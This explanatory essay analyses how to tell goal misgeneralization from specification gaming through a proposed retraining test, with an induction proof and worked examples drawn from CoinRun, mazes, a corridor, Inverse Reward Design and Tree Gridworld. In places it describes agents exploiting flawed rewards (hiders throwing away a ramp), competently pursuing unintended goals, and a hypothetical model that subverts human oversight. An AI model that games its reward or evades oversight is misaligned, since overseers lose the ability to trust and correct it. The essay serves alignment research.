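# Retraining tests for goal misgeneralization when the intended and the flawed reward agree on every visited training state

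## What is the retraining test, and what is it meant to show?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine learning system that received correct feedback in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Specification gaming is a related failure in which the feedback itself was wrong, and the system scores well on the reward its designers wrote by behaving in ways they did not want. The retraining test is meant to tell the two apart. The designers retrain the system, changing only the reward to one that expresses what they want, and see whether the failure remains.

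Both failures are easiest to describe in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its environment (such as the screen of a video game), chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. The reward is its only information about what the designers want. The agent chooses actions using a learned rule called its policy, which in current systems is a neural network with many adjustable parameters. After each batch of steps, a learning algorithm adjusts those parameters to make actions more likely if they brought more reward than expected and less likely if they brought less.

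"Reward" can mean either a reward function or the numbers an agent receives in training. A reward function assigns a number to every possible transition, which consists of a state, the agent's action in it and the state that follows. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as R: S × A × S → ℝ, where S and A are the sets of all valid states and actions. S includes a great many states that the agent will never meet in training. During training, the agent receives one number for each step it takes. These numbers match the reward function on those steps, but they don't show what the function assigns to transitions the agent never made.

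The intended reward is the reward function that expresses what the designers want in every situation. A flawed reward differs from it in at least one possible situation, which might not come up in training.

### One failure, two explanations

Specification gaming can be visible to anyone who watches the training and looks at the scores. *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal* gives the example of a hide-and-seek game between two teams, in which the hiders exploited a glitch to throw a ramp out of the play area. The seekers needed that ramp to win, and the reward function rewarded the hiders for removing it, even though they should not have done so.

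In goal misgeneralization, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it, the goal an AI learns looks right throughout training and proves wrong only after people deploy the system. The behaviour must also be competent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes it from capability misgeneralization, in which the policy acts incompetently under unfamiliar conditions. For example, a delivery robot that walks briskly across ice to the wrong house may have learned the wrong goal, whereas one that falls over on the ice has a capability problem.

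An observer often cannot tell from bad behaviour alone whether the reward was flawed or the model learned the wrong goal from a sound reward. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings, gave competent answers to questions about how to commit crimes such as robbing a shop, and either explanation could fit those answers. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports a conjecture, which it labels speculative, that this was goal misgeneralization. On that account, the ratings were sound, but the model learned too broad a goal from them, something like answering any question. On a rival account, OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so the ratings favoured such answers and the model did what it had been rewarded for.

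The designers need to know whether the reward was bad or the agent misgeneralized from a good one, because the repairs differ. A bad reward needs to be replaced with a better one. For misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues suggest more varied training environments or a different inductive bias, which is a learning algorithm's tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit its experience equally well. General improvements to the agent may even do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans using one internal model to predict the results of its actions and another to estimate their reward. If the reward model is systematically biased, better predictions let the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

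### The CoinRun experiment

Informal discussion of such failures goes back at least to 2016. Langosco and colleagues then provided what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations, and their best-known case is a video game. (They took the name "goal misgeneralization" from the AI researcher Rohin Shah; an earlier version of their paper had "objective robustness failure".)

The game is CoinRun, from the Procgen suite, in which a program generates the levels. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives any reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent saw only the pixels of the screen and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels. That variety matters because an agent that had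 memorized a few sequences of moves would have failed on a new level, and its failure would have shown nothing about its goals.

For the test, the researchers put the coin at a random accessible place in the level. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level, often missing the coin altogether. This behaviour was consistent across training runs with different random seeds. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to "move right" rather than to move to the coin, probably because moving right is easier to learn. They saw the same pattern in a maze where a piece of cheese had always been in the upper right corner during training.

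What exactly the agent had learned is an inference from its behaviour, and the researchers did some work to narrow it down. Their learning algorithm trains two parts side by side: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimate rose sharply near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, but the actor kept going right and went through the wall in all 114 cases. So "the learned goal" is shorthand even in this simple game, where actor and critic had picked up two different substitutes for the coin. Neither substitute was the coin, though, and for the argument about rewards that is the part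 that counts. (The paper also has a formal definition of goal misgeneralization, which compares how well goal-directed and undirected models account for the behaviour.)

CoinRun became the standard example because its reward looks correctly specified. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that the agent gets the 10 points if and only if it collects the coin. A program applies this rule in the test levels just as it did in training, and the agent scores poorly in the test. Langosco and colleagues use this to distinguish two kinds of failure. An agent that exploits a misspecified reward scores highly on it, while a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on the same reward it was trained with. Ngo (2022) makes the same distinction in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, describing goal misgeneralization as competent, undesirable behaviour that gets low reward under the original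 reward function.

Extra points for speed probably would not have helped the agent generalize towards the coin, though *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal*, a post by a self-described beginner in machine learning, raises the possibility. The coin was at the end of every training level, so a larger speed bonus would have rewarded the same run to the same spot. The agent also already had some reason to hurry, because training discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, which made a coin 100 steps away worth about 9.05 points instead of 10.

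### The test as a procedure

Written out in steps, the retraining test goes like this:

1. Take an agent whose policy came from training under the original reward function, and record what it does wrong in deployment.
2. Write down the intended reward as a function that covers training and deployment situations alike. In a game this may be one line of code. For a system that learns from human ratings, somebody has to decide how people would have rated answers that they never saw.
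3. Train a new agent from scratch. Keep the network, the learning algorithm, the training situations and the random seed, and replace only the reward function.
4. Put the new agent into the same deployment situations and look for the same failure.

If the failure disappears after retraining, the designers blame the original reward and call the case specification gaming. If it remains, they blame the learned goal and call it goal misgeneralization.

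The retraining test follows the logic of a controlled experiment, which changes one factor and holds the rest fixed. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* bases a definition on the same idea. In its diagrams, one mechanism of a system has a causal link to another if retraining under a change to the first would change the second, with all other mechanisms fixed. The retraining test applies this to one pair, the reward function and the policy, and to one change, from the original reward to the intended one.

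No published work seems to propose the retraining test in exactly these words. It is a reconstruction of a claim found almost everywhere in the literature, that goal misgeneralization can happen even when the specification is correct. Langosco and colleagues write that it may lead to failure "even if the reward function is perfectly specified", and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* has nearly the same sentence. DeepMind (2022) describes two possible models that behave identically in training, one of which would later try to subvert human oversight, and holds that either could emerge from a specification that rewards only intended behaviour. If the claim is right, correcting the reward and training again should not cure the failure.

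The converse also has an informal version. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* imagines a question-answering AI that kidnaps people and forces them to ask it easy questions. The post says it is tempting to blame the reward, because the AI would not have kidnapped anyone if the reward function had penalized it. (In the title, "outer" misalignment is a fault in the reward, and "inner" misalignment is a fault in what the system learned from it.) This reasoning tacitly assumes that a kidnapping, or something close enough to one, occurs during training, since otherwise the AI could not learn from the penalty.

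Ngo comes closest to an actual definition. He suggests measuring how much the designers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour, and blaming the reward if correcting a few of them would have been enough. The retraining test is similar, but it changes the reward function rather than the individual rewards the agent receives in training. Whether those rewards also change depends on where the two functions differ.

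The test's two verdicts do not cover every case. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that both faults can be present at once, when the designers specify the goal imperfectly and the system then also generalizes badly. The second agent may then fail because it generalizes badly, even though the designers have corrected the reward, and the test would wrongly suggest that the original reward was sound. A second agent that is merely incompetent in deployment supports neither diagnosis, since the test presupposes a competent failure.

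### Where the pay is the same

Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment amounts to the second half of a retraining test. The agent was trained with the intended reward but still failed, and the usual explanation is that it had learned the wrong goal. In the first half, a hypothetical careless designer wants the agent to collect coins but writes a rule that gives 10 points for reaching the place at the right-hand end where the coin always is during training, and 0 for everything else. This reward is flawed because, if the coin were in the middle of a level, the agent would earn 10 points by running straight past it to the end.

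Suppose an agent trains under this rule and, when tested, runs to the end of the level and skips the coin. This looks like plain specification gaming, because the agent did exactly what the rule rewards. The designer now applies the retraining test, replacing the careless reward with the proper coin reward and training again. But in every training level the coin is at the right-hand end, so the agent reaches both on the same step. The two rewards therefore give 10 on that step and 0 on every other step throughout training. Judging by the published experiment, the retrained agent will probably also head for the end and ignore the coin. The failure would then remain, so by the intended reading the designer should attribute it to the learned goal, even though the rule in the first run was wrong.

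## Why does retraining change nothing when the two rewards agree on every visited state?

The published CoinRun result shows only what the careless designer's second run would probably produce. If that run starts from the same network parameters and random seed as the first, we can prove that it produces an agent with exactly the same parameters. The only information the learning algorithm gets from either reward function is the reward for each transition that occurs in training, and both functions give the same rewards for those transitions.

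### The proof by induction

The CoinRun agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes PPO as a loop. Several copies of the agent run the current policy for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm then computes new parameters in a few passes over those steps and their rewards, and the new policy collects the next batch.

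Some notation makes the argument exact. Let θₖ stand for everything the program carries into round k: the weights of the network, the internal averages of the optimizer and the point that each unfinished episode has reached. Let ω be the random seed, which fixes every random draw in the run, such as the layout of the levels and the choice among actions. Let Dₖ be the batch of transitions from round k, and R(Dₖ) the list of numbers that the reward function R gives to them. One round is then:

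Dₖ = collect(θₖ, ω)

θₖ₊₁ = update(θₖ, Dₖ, R(Dₖ), ω)

The reward function is absent from the first line. In the second line it appears only through its values on the batch.

Two runs have the same θ₀ and the same ω, but the first uses the flawed reward F and the second uses the intended reward I. The claim is that if F and I give the same number to every transition that the first run visits, then θₖ is the same in both runs for every k.

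This holds at k = 0 because the designers set it up that way. Suppose it holds at some round k. Both runs then use the same policy in the same levels with the same random draws, so they produce the same batch Dₖ. Because this batch comes from the first run, F(Dₖ) = I(Dₖ) by assumption. The update therefore has the same inputs in both runs and returns the same θₖ₊₁. By induction, the two final policies are identical, so if the first agent runs past the coin in deployment, the second does too when given the same situation and random draws.

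The assumption covers only the states visited in the first run, but it is enough to ensure that the second agent never reaches a state where the two reward functions differ. The second agent can't leave the path of the first run until it receives a different reward. The first different reward would have to come on a transition that both runs share, and the functions agree on those transitions. So nobody has to check separately which states the second run visits.

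Several conditions are built into this:

- The starting parameters, the seed, the levels, the settings and the length of training are the same in both runs.
- The rewards agree exactly on each visited transition. Similar totals per episode are not enough.
- The reward function affects training only through the numbers it gives to visited transitions.
- The deployed agent does not receive its reward as an input.

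The last condition usually holds, but there are exceptions. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and that observes its own past rewards. During training this makes no difference to the proof, since the observed rewards are equal too. In deployment, however, F and I could feed different numbers to two identical policies, and the policies could then act differently. (In the event, their agent followed a misleading partner from one wrong sphere to the next while its penalties mounted.)

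The proof is an instance of a more general fact about reward functions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that if a change to the reward leaves an object unchanged, it also leaves unchanged everything that can be computed from that object. The paper uses the word "mask" for a change confined to a chosen set of transitions. Replacing the careless reward with the coin reward is a mask of transitions that training never visits. It doesn't change the rewards in the training log, and the algorithm computes the final policy from that log. The induction is still needed because the policies that the earlier rewards produced affect which transitions enter the log.

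### Where the reward enters an update

The third condition is the one that a sceptic should check, since a modern learning algorithm does a good deal more than add up rewards. In the basic policy-gradient method, on which PPO builds, the algorithm changes the parameters in the direction

ĝ = average over steps t of ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Âₜ

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took in state sₜ, and the gradient ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that raises that probability fastest. This factor depends on the policy, the state and the action, and the reward plays no part in it. The other factor, Âₜ, is the estimated advantage: how much better the action turned out than the critic had expected. Schulman and colleagues compute it from one-step surprises δ:

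δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

V is the critic's estimate, γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how quickly later prediction errors lose weight. The reward appears as rₜ, a single number for a step the agent actually took.

This example uses γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, as in the CoinRun experiments, and ignores any rescaling of rewards. Suppose, for illustration, that the critic estimates 5.9 two steps before the end of an episode and 6 one step before it. On the final step the agent touches the coin, receives 10 and the episode ends, so δ = 10 − 6 = 4. On the step before, the reward is 0 and δ = 0.999 × 6 − 5.9, or about 0.09. That earlier step's advantage is about 0.09 + 0.949 × 4 = 3.89, and the algorithm makes the action more likely in proportion. All of these figures are the same under the careless rule.

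The critic gives a value to any state, including states that never occurred in training, but it extrapolates the values of unvisited states from visited ones. It starts from the same weights in both runs, and training moves its estimates towards targets made up of delivered rewards and its own earlier estimates, so the reward function's values for unvisited states never affect it. The CoinRun critic's high values for the end of a level without a coin are badly wrong for the coin reward and roughly right for the flawed one, but a critic trained with the same seed under either reward would give the same values.

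PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, and it can add a bonus for keeping action choices random. Both depend only on the policy's probabilities. Langosco and colleagues also normalized their rewards. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) documents how the standard PPO code does this. The code divides each reward by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum of the rewards so far, and it clips rewards to a preset range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10. The rolling sum includes only delivered rewards, and the clipping range does not depend on the reward function. Dividing instead by the largest value that the reward function takes on any state could break the condition. If the flawed reward gave 1,000 to a state that no training level contains, every delivered reward in that run would shrink, and the two runs could diverge at the first update.

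Other learning algorithms fit the same scheme. Shah and colleagues note that many of them train on a dataset of transitions with their rewards. Deep Q-learning, for instance, stores the agent's recent transitions, typically the last million, and learns from random samples of them. If we count the stored transitions as part of θₖ, the same induction applies.

### Equal rewards and equal best policies

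Agreement on every visited transition is a strict requirement, and most of the literature on goal misgeneralization uses looser ones. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level "proxy non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the true one. They point out that such a level never gives a training signal against pursuing the unintended goal optimally. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines a "training-compatible goal set" as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's action in each training state has the highest expected reward. For CoinRun, this set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

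Both definitions compare the behaviour that the rewards favour. The induction also requires the reward values to match, because a learning algorithm updates on those values. Suppose a third designer gives the CoinRun agent 1 point for each new stretch of ground it covers to the right. In a level with the coin at the far end, the best policy may well be the same as under the coin reward. But this agent receives points from its first steps, while the coin reward gives it nothing until it reaches the coin. The first updates therefore differ, and so do the resulting policies and the batches they collect. Retraining with this reward might still end in the same failure, but the proof does not guarantee it.

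For the same reason, the result does not cover every known case of goal misgeneralization. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent in a maze received a reward for each chest it opened and needed one key per chest. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. One can describe the agent as pursuing a reward for keys, but that reward would have differed from the chest reward as soon as the agent picked up its first key in training, so training under the two rewards would have produced different runs.

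### Other seeds

Designers who retrain a system may not have kept the original seed, or they may want several runs. A second version of the result covers these cases, but it needs a stronger assumption and its conclusion is about probabilities.

Let T_R(ω) be the final policy that training produces under reward function R with seed ω, where ω now also determines the starting parameters. Assume that F and I agree on every transition that training could visit under any seed. The first version then applies to each seed separately, so T_F(ω) = T_I(ω) for every ω, and the distribution over final policies is the same under both rewards. For example, if 70 per cent of seeds produce an agent that ignores the coin under F, the same seeds do so under I.

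The agent could visit nearly any state that the levels and controls allow, because a PPO policy normally gives every action some probability and acts almost at random early in training. In CoinRun, the coin reward and the careless reward still agree on all of these states, because no sequence of moves in the training levels separates the coin from its place.

More data would not help either. Skalse and colleagues call a transition reachable if some possible trajectory from a starting state includes it. They prove that even knowing the exact total reward of every possible complete trajectory would not be enough to work out the rewards of unreachable transitions. Ten times as many training levels from the same generator would leave the coin reward and the careless reward just as hard to tell apart.

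Retraining with a new seed can make the test misleading. Shah and colleagues observe that which of several well-performing functions a network learns depends on its inductive biases and on random effects such as its starting weights. If 70 per cent of seeds lead to the failure, as in the earlier case, designers who correct a failing agent's reward and retrain once with a new seed have a 0.3 probability of seeing the failure disappear. They would then credit the new reward for a change caused by the seed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns in general terms that "a single lucky seed is not evidence" and tells projects to run several. For CoinRun the risk is probably small, since the failure was consistent across seeds. Each CoinRun run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so running ten seeds under each reward would take 600 hours. Under the assumption of this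 subsection, any difference between the two groups of ten would be due to chance.

### Rounding errors on real hardware

The first version of the result requires that the same program with the same seed always produce the same parameters. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) tested whether this is possible in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They gave each source of randomness its own fixed seed, switched the graphics processor to deterministic operations, and trained five agents by deep Q-learning on the Atari game Breakout for 20 million steps. The agents' network weights matched at every check, and their learning curves were identical.

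They then let the processor run in its ordinary mode and changed nothing else. Parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and because computers round after each addition, the totals can differ in the last digits. The agents' final scores averaged 126.5 with a standard deviation of 15.7, about 12 per cent of the mean. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this spread to the rounding differences. For tens of thousands of steps, the differences are too slight to change any action. Eventually one agent makes a different move, sees a different state and learns from it, and the runs diverge from there. Even the deterministic program gave different learning curves on two machines with different processors and software versions.

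On ordinary hardware, then, two runs with the same seed usually differ, even when the reward is unchanged. Identical runs are an idealization that current software doesn't fully achieve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that PyTorch's deterministic setting can slow training and may not cover every operation.

The claim about distributions still holds, provided the two rewards agree on every state training could visit. Rounding errors can be treated as a random input, like the seed. For any given seed and set of rounding errors, both rewards lead to the same policy, so if the errors have the same distribution under F and I, the final policies do too. The distribution of errors might differ slightly if the code for one reward is slower and changes the timing of operations on the processor, but this would be unrelated to what either reward function favours.

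The Breakout agents all trained under one reward function, so the experiment confirms the determinism that the proof relies on but does not test the step from one reward function to two. Only the logical argument supports that step.

### A corridor with two features

An example simple enough to work out by hand illustrates the result and shows what determines the agent's behaviour if the choice between the rewards does not. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor and chooses left or right. It then walks to that end, and the episode finishes. Reward A gives 1 for reaching the coin, and reward B gives 1 for reaching the right-hand end. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end.

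The agent has two input features. The first, x₁, is +1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The second, x₂, is always 2, so it carries no information about the coin. Two weights turn these into a preference for going right:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The probability of going right is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is one half at z = 0 and approaches 1 as z grows. Both weights start at zero.

In every training episode the features are (1, 2). If the agent goes left, it receives 0 under both rewards, and the simplest policy-gradient rule leaves the weights unchanged. If it goes right, it receives 1 under both, and the rule adds (1 − p) × (1, 2) to the weights, times a learning rate, set here to 1. The first move to the right therefore changes the weights from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1). The preference is now 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, and the agent goes right with probability 0.92. The next move to the right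 adds 0.076 × (1, 2), which gives about (0.58, 1.15). Each update is a multiple of (1, 2) because those are the only features the agent sees. A critic that subtracts an expected reward would change the size of the updates but not their direction. After any amount of training, the weights are (g, 2g) for some positive number g, and g is the same under A and B if the seed is the same.

Then the designers put the coin on the left. The features become (−1, 2), and the preference for going right is

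−g + 2 × 2g = 3g

This is positive, so both agents favour the right-hand end, away from the coin. After the two updates above they go there with probability 0.85, and with more training the probability approaches 1. Although the two agents have the same weights, the one trained under A now tends to miss the reward it trained on, while the one trained under B tends to collect its own.

The result depends on the constant feature having the value 2. If its value were c instead, training would give the weights (g, cg), and with the coin on the left the preference for going right would be (c² − 1)g. At c = 2 this is 3g, and the agent goes right. At c = 1 it is zero, and the agent chooses at random. At c = ½ it is −0.75g, and the agent goes left to the coin. It does this under reward B as well, so a designer who wrote the flawed reward would get the intended behaviour and might never notice the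 mistake. The scale of this one feature determines which outcome occurs, because gradient learning builds up weight faster on larger inputs. Changing the reward from A to B has no effect in any of these cases.

The random seed also affects the result in this example, because it sets the starting weights. If the weights start at (a, b) instead of zero, training under either reward takes them to (a + g, b + 2g), and with the coin on the left the preference for going right is 2b − a + 3g. An agent that starts at (1.5, −0.5) favours the coin until g passes about 0.83. If training stops before then, this agent favours the coin under either reward, while one that started from zero favours the right-hand end.

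A network that learns from pixels has no hand-set feature scale, but its structure and starting weights have a comparable influence. Langosco and colleagues write that the mapping from states to rewards is underspecified in CoinRun, and that misgeneralization is unavoidable there if the algorithm's inductive biases don't match the intended behaviour. One of their maze experiments shows such a bias. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem, the agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour counted for more than shape. A reward for reaching anything yellow would have given the same values throughout training as a reward for reaching any line, so the agent would have been just as likely to prefer yellow under either.

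## When can a difference between the rewards still change the result?

The induction proof guarantees that retraining will repeat the first run only while its conditions hold, and real training often breaks one of them. The two rewards may differ on a state that training reaches, even if only once in a long run. They may favour the same behaviour but reward it by different amounts or at different times. The reward function may also affect the deployed agent through something other than the reward values it gives in training. In all these cases, correcting the reward can change the result, but a changed result doesn't always mean that the original reward caused the misgeneralization.

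### Disagreements that training rarely meets

Suppose a bug in the CoinRun level generator rarely puts the coin in the middle of a training level. An agent that touches this coin receives 10 under the coin reward and 0 under the careless reward, so the two rewards disagree on a visited transition. Let p be the probability, over random seeds, that a training run includes at least one such disagreement. The proof covers p = 0. When p is small but positive, the two rewards can lead to different final policies, but only on a small share of seeds.

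A standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are is their total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets A of outcomes

An outcome here is a final policy, so A might be the set of policies that ignore the coin in deployment. If the distance is 0.05 and 70 per cent of seeds produce such a policy under the flawed reward F, then between 65 and 75 per cent do so under the intended reward I.

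The distance between the two distributions of final policies is at most p. If both trainings use the same seed, they are identical until the first disagreement between the rewards, so either both reach it on the same step or neither does. If neither does, they end with the same policy. One final policy can therefore be inside a set A and the other outside it only for seeds with a disagreement, which have total probability p. So |P(A) − Q(A)| is at most p for every A. The argument still holds with rounding errors if they count as part of the seed, as before.

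Disagreements that are very unlikely at any one step can be quite likely over a whole run. If a run has N steps and the rewards disagree at each step with probability at most e, then p is at most N × e, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. The CoinRun agents trained for 200 million steps. At one chance in a billion per step, the bound is 0.2, and p would be about 0.18 if the steps were independent. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would require a chance of one in 20 billion per step. At one in 100 million, the bound is 2, which doesn't constrain p.

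The bound is a worst case, and the real effect may be much smaller. After one different reward, the two runs will usually end with different parameters, much as rounding errors separated the Breakout agents. But the share of seeds that produce agents that ignore the coin might hardly change. A single disagreement could also matter a great deal if one reward function assigns it an extreme value, because the CoinRun code's normalization would then shrink later rewards.

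### Rewards with the same best policies

Two reward functions can have the same best policies and still differ on almost every visited transition. The simplest example is positive rescaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive constant. Multiplying every reward by 10, so that the coin gives 100 instead of 10, doesn't change which policy gets the most reward.

Multiplying the reward by a constant can still change what an agent learns, depending on the algorithm. Langosco and colleagues normalized their rewards, which cancels a constant factor almost completely, but the corridor agent from the previous section does not. The agent that starts with weights (1.5, −0.5) favours the coin until its accumulated training, g, passes about 0.83. With a reward of 1, its first move to the right brings g to 0.38, and it needs about 20 rewarded moves to pass 0.83. With a reward of 10, the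 first move brings g to 3.8. If training stops after one rewarded move and the designers then put the coin on the left, the agent goes right with probability 0.20 if the reward was 1 and more than 0.999 if it was 10. Designers who changed the reward from 10 to 1 as a correction would therefore see the failure mostly disappear, although both rewards are given for the same thing.

Potential-based shaping is a less obvious example. It adds a term to the reward for every transition:

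R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ assigns a number to each state, with 0 for the state in which an episode ends. Skalse and colleagues credit Ng and others (1999) with the proof that shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. It does so because the extra terms cancel over an episode. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy's total reward from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount.

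Suppose a CoinRun level is divided into ten stretches, and Φ counts how many the agent has completed. With γ = 0.999, the agent gains 0.999 × 4 − 3 = 0.996 points for going from three to four, and loses 0.004 points for each step it stands still at four. If it touches the coin when Φ is 9, it receives 10 − 9 = 1 point instead of 10, because it has already collected most of the reward on the way. This shaped reward counts as flawed because it differs from the coin reward, but an agent that maximized it perfectly would fetch the coin from anywhere in the level.

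A learning agent may still behave differently with and without the shaping. The critic's one-step prediction errors, r + γV(s′) − V(s), would be the same under both rewards if its value estimate under the shaped reward were lower by Φ(s) in every state, because the potentials would then cancel. But the retraining test starts the critic from the same weights under both rewards, so the errors differ and so do the first updates, as they did with the reward for covering new ground. One agent might end up running right and the other fetching coins. If the failure disappeared once the designers removed the shaping, the test would classify it as specification gaming, even though the original reward had exactly the same optimal policies as the intended one.

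### Keys and chests

The goals of collecting keys and opening chests are more loosely related in Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests maze, described earlier. The agent hoarded keys once they outnumbered the chests, although each chest uses up only one key and only opening a chest earns a reward.

In a training maze with three keys and six chests, for example, the agent can open only three chests, so every key is worth fetching. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, half the keys are useless, and fetching them delays opening the remaining chests, which lowers the discounted reward. The trained agent fetched them anyway, and occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen for the keys it already held. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys because this goal is less sparse than opening chests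 and the two coincided in training.

The agent in this experiment trained under the correct reward. For a full retraining test, suppose a careless designer had first given 1 point per key and nothing per chest. In a maze with three keys and six chests, both rewards can total 3 points, but they give those points on different steps. Their best policies also differ, because an agent rewarded only for keys has no reason to visit a chest. Retraining with the chest reward could therefore change the learned policy substantially, and the second agent would presumably open chests where the first did not. Retraining would probably not fix the other failure, hoarding surplus keys, since the published agent also hoarded them. That result would be an experimental finding about what agents learn from the chest reward, and a different result would have been possible, whereas the proof rules that out in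 CoinRun.

### Planning with the written reward

The proof also assumes that the deployed agent uses only its learned policy. Some agents instead use the reward function when they act. They predict which states each course of action would lead through, add up the rewards and choose the course with the highest total. If one of those states never occurred in training, its reward directly affects the choice.

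Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, study a robot of this kind. Its designer, Alice, wants it to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. The maps she has in mind contain only dirt, grass and targets, so her reward function doesn't penalize lava. In the paper's simulations, the training map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps are 5 per cent lava.

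Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, the direct route takes five steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour around the lava takes seven. Alice's reward gives −5 for the direct route and −7 for the detour, so the robot drives into the lava. The intended reward, which also subtracts 100 points for crossing lava, gives −105 for the direct route and −7 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. The two rewards agree everywhere on the training map, but replacing one with the other changes what the robot does. In this case the retraining test gives the right answer, because the robot's original route is the best one under the reward Alice wrote.

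Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants, to be read in the light of the maps she was thinking of. They describe a reward function by a list of weights, one for each feature, such as grass or lava. If w* stands for the true weights, the probability that Alice writes the weights w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average amount of each feature that the robot meets on the training map when it plans with w̃, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The map has no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero, and the true weight for lava drops out of both the formula and its normalizing constant. The reward Alice wrote therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. The robot then samples reward functions that fit the evidence and plans for the worst of them, which keeps it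 away from lava. In the simulations, such robots entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. As the paper acknowledges, the robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a giant pot of gold.

The written reward affects this cautious robot only through φ̃, which depends on routes through the training map. If F and I produce the same routes there, the robot draws the same conclusions from both and, apart from random sampling, acts the same way in deployment, even if one of them explicitly penalizes lava. Correcting the reward therefore changes how the literal planner behaves but not how the cautious robot does, although both consult a reward function when they act.

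### Learning that never stops

A system that keeps learning after deployment may later reach a state where the two rewards disagree. Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld environment has no episodes and no separate test phase. The agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid with up to ten trees and gets 1 point for each tree it chops down. New trees appear faster when more are standing. By the paper's formula, the probability of a new tree is about 0.29 with nine trees left, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none.

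The agent learned on 256 copies of the grid at once. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped anything. Its reward rose as it improved, until it had cleared every tree from most of the copies, and then it earned almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to stop chopping when six or fewer trees remained, and the grids usually held six to nine. In a variant where nothing grows back on a bare grid, the agent never recovered.

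The reward was correct throughout, because sustainable chopping earns the most in the long run. To turn this into a retraining example, suppose the designers had also meant to deduct 5 points for chopping the last tree on a grid but left this out of the first reward. The two rewards agree as long as every grid has a tree left. If learning stopped before any grid ran out, retraining would change nothing. But learning continues, so the agent becomes skilled enough to reach states where the rewards differ, and it could then learn restraint sooner because of the penalty.

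But the corrected reward cannot prevent the first clearance. Runs with the two rewards and the same seed are identical until some copy loses its last tree, so that copy is cleared on the same step in both. In the variant without regrowth, it stays bare. For a system that never stops learning, the visited states include every state it will ever learn from, and designers cannot list these when they run the test.

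### Choosing among checkpoints

Designers often save an agent's parameters at intervals during training and deploy the saved version, or checkpoint, that scores best. Shah and colleagues did this when they repeated the CoinRun experiment. For each of ten seeds, they kept the parameters with the highest mean reward over as many as 500,000 updates. If designers score checkpoints on the training levels, F and I give the same scores and lead to the same checkpoint. On other levels, the scores may differ, which may lead to different checkpoints.

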